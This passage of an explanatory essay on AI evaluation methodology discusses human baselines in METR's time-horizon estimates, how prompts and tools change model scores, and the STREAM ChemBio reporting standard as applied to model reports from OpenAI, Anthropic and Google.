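The 444 billion minutes (about 840,000 years) is the task length at which Claude Opus 4.5's curve crosses the human one. It is so large because the two curves fall at almost the same rate (β is −0.40 for the model and −0.38 for people), so calculating it means dividing by a number close to zero. The author warns against taking the figure literally and agrees that METR needs better human data. The forecast date for models overtaking people at every task length moves much less, from early to late 2026, but it relies on extending a fitted trend.

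A fixed target can't show whether a model is better than people. For long tasks, the human record can't show this either if a plausible change in people's effort reduces the estimate from 840,000 years to 36 minutes. The record does show that a model beat these particular participants under METR's pay scheme.

METR could test its explanation by randomly assigning new participants to the old scheme or to one that doesn't reward leaving early. Fifty attempts under each scheme would be enough to distinguish a success rate of 22% from one of 50%. At up to eight hours each, the 100 attempts would take at most 800 hours, about a third of the human time in METR's original study.

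### Models can be under-tested too

Poor prompts or unsuitable tools can lower a model's score, just as boredom lowers a person's. Zhou and colleagues ran the model Kimi K2.6 on their office tasks with several setups. It scored 17.0 in their main test. In a separate system that divides work between agents, it scored 14.4 when it could only write code and 0.8 when it could only operate programs through the screen. If they had tested only the last setup, they might have concluded that the model was useless for office work.

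The best setup also depends on the benchmark. In the same system, Kimi K2.6 scored 77.6 on office tasks from OSWorld, an older computer-use benchmark, with code and screen control combined, and 55.6 with code alone. On Zhou and colleagues' tasks, combining the two was slightly worse than code alone. A benchmark maker therefore can't assume that a setup that worked elsewhere will produce a model's best score on new tasks.

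*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a standard for reporting tests of whether models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It asks evaluators to report their prompts, tools, sampling methods and limits on time or tokens. In a sample report included in the standard, evaluators read the records of a pilot run to look for failures caused by the test setup, then adjust the prompts and tools. Pilots of human studies can similarly show whether participants misunderstand the instructions or the answer form.

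### What evaluators should report about people

McCaslin and colleagues drew up the standard in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. For each item, it specifies a minimum and the further details needed for full credit. When a report includes human results, the items are as follows:

| Subject | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
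| Participants | Number and qualifications | How the evaluators recruited them, and any likely bias in the sample |
| Results | Suitable summary scores | Uncertainty, the reason for choosing those scores, and differences between the human and AI tests |
| Conditions | Time allowed and resources available | How the evaluators motivated people, the time spent on a typical question, and any problems |

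If evaluators don't test people, they should explain why and offer another comparison. The standard's sample report describes an imaginary study of 15 experts who earn $200 an hour and bonuses of up to $200 for high scores. Afterwards, 14 of the 15 rate their own effort at least 8 out of 10. People may exaggerate their effort, but the ratings are very easy to collect.

EvoBrowseComp meets the minimum by these criteria because Wang and colleagues report the number and qualifications of their evaluators, the solve rates, the time limit and the permitted tools. For full credit, they would also need to report uncertainty, recruitment and motivation. LiveBrowseComp falls below the minimum because it doesn't state how many people took part.

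McCaslin and colleagues don't specifically ask for the number of questions each person attempted or the rule that ended an attempt. These details matter more when each failure takes two hours than in their sample study, where a question takes 7.5 minutes on average. Makers of search benchmarks should report both, along with any checks for hidden AI use.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sixteen of the 23 criteria were at least partly met by at least one report for some test, and no report met the other seven. Each report met fewer criteria for its best-documented test: 11 of 20 applicable criteria for o3, 11 of 23 for Claude and 5 of 19 for Gemini.

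All three reports came out before the standard, so they could not have followed it, and these results describe existing practice. Reed and colleagues chose them because they were among the most detailed available, which suggests that other companies' reports contained less. Two of the three reports included human scores on a test of practical virology knowledge, but the Gemini report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models.

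Reed and colleagues compared Gemini's results on six tests with experts' published scores. The model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. However, the virology comparison favours the model, because the experts had to identify every correct option while Gemini had to choose only one. Under the standard, evaluators should disclose such differences between human and AI tests.
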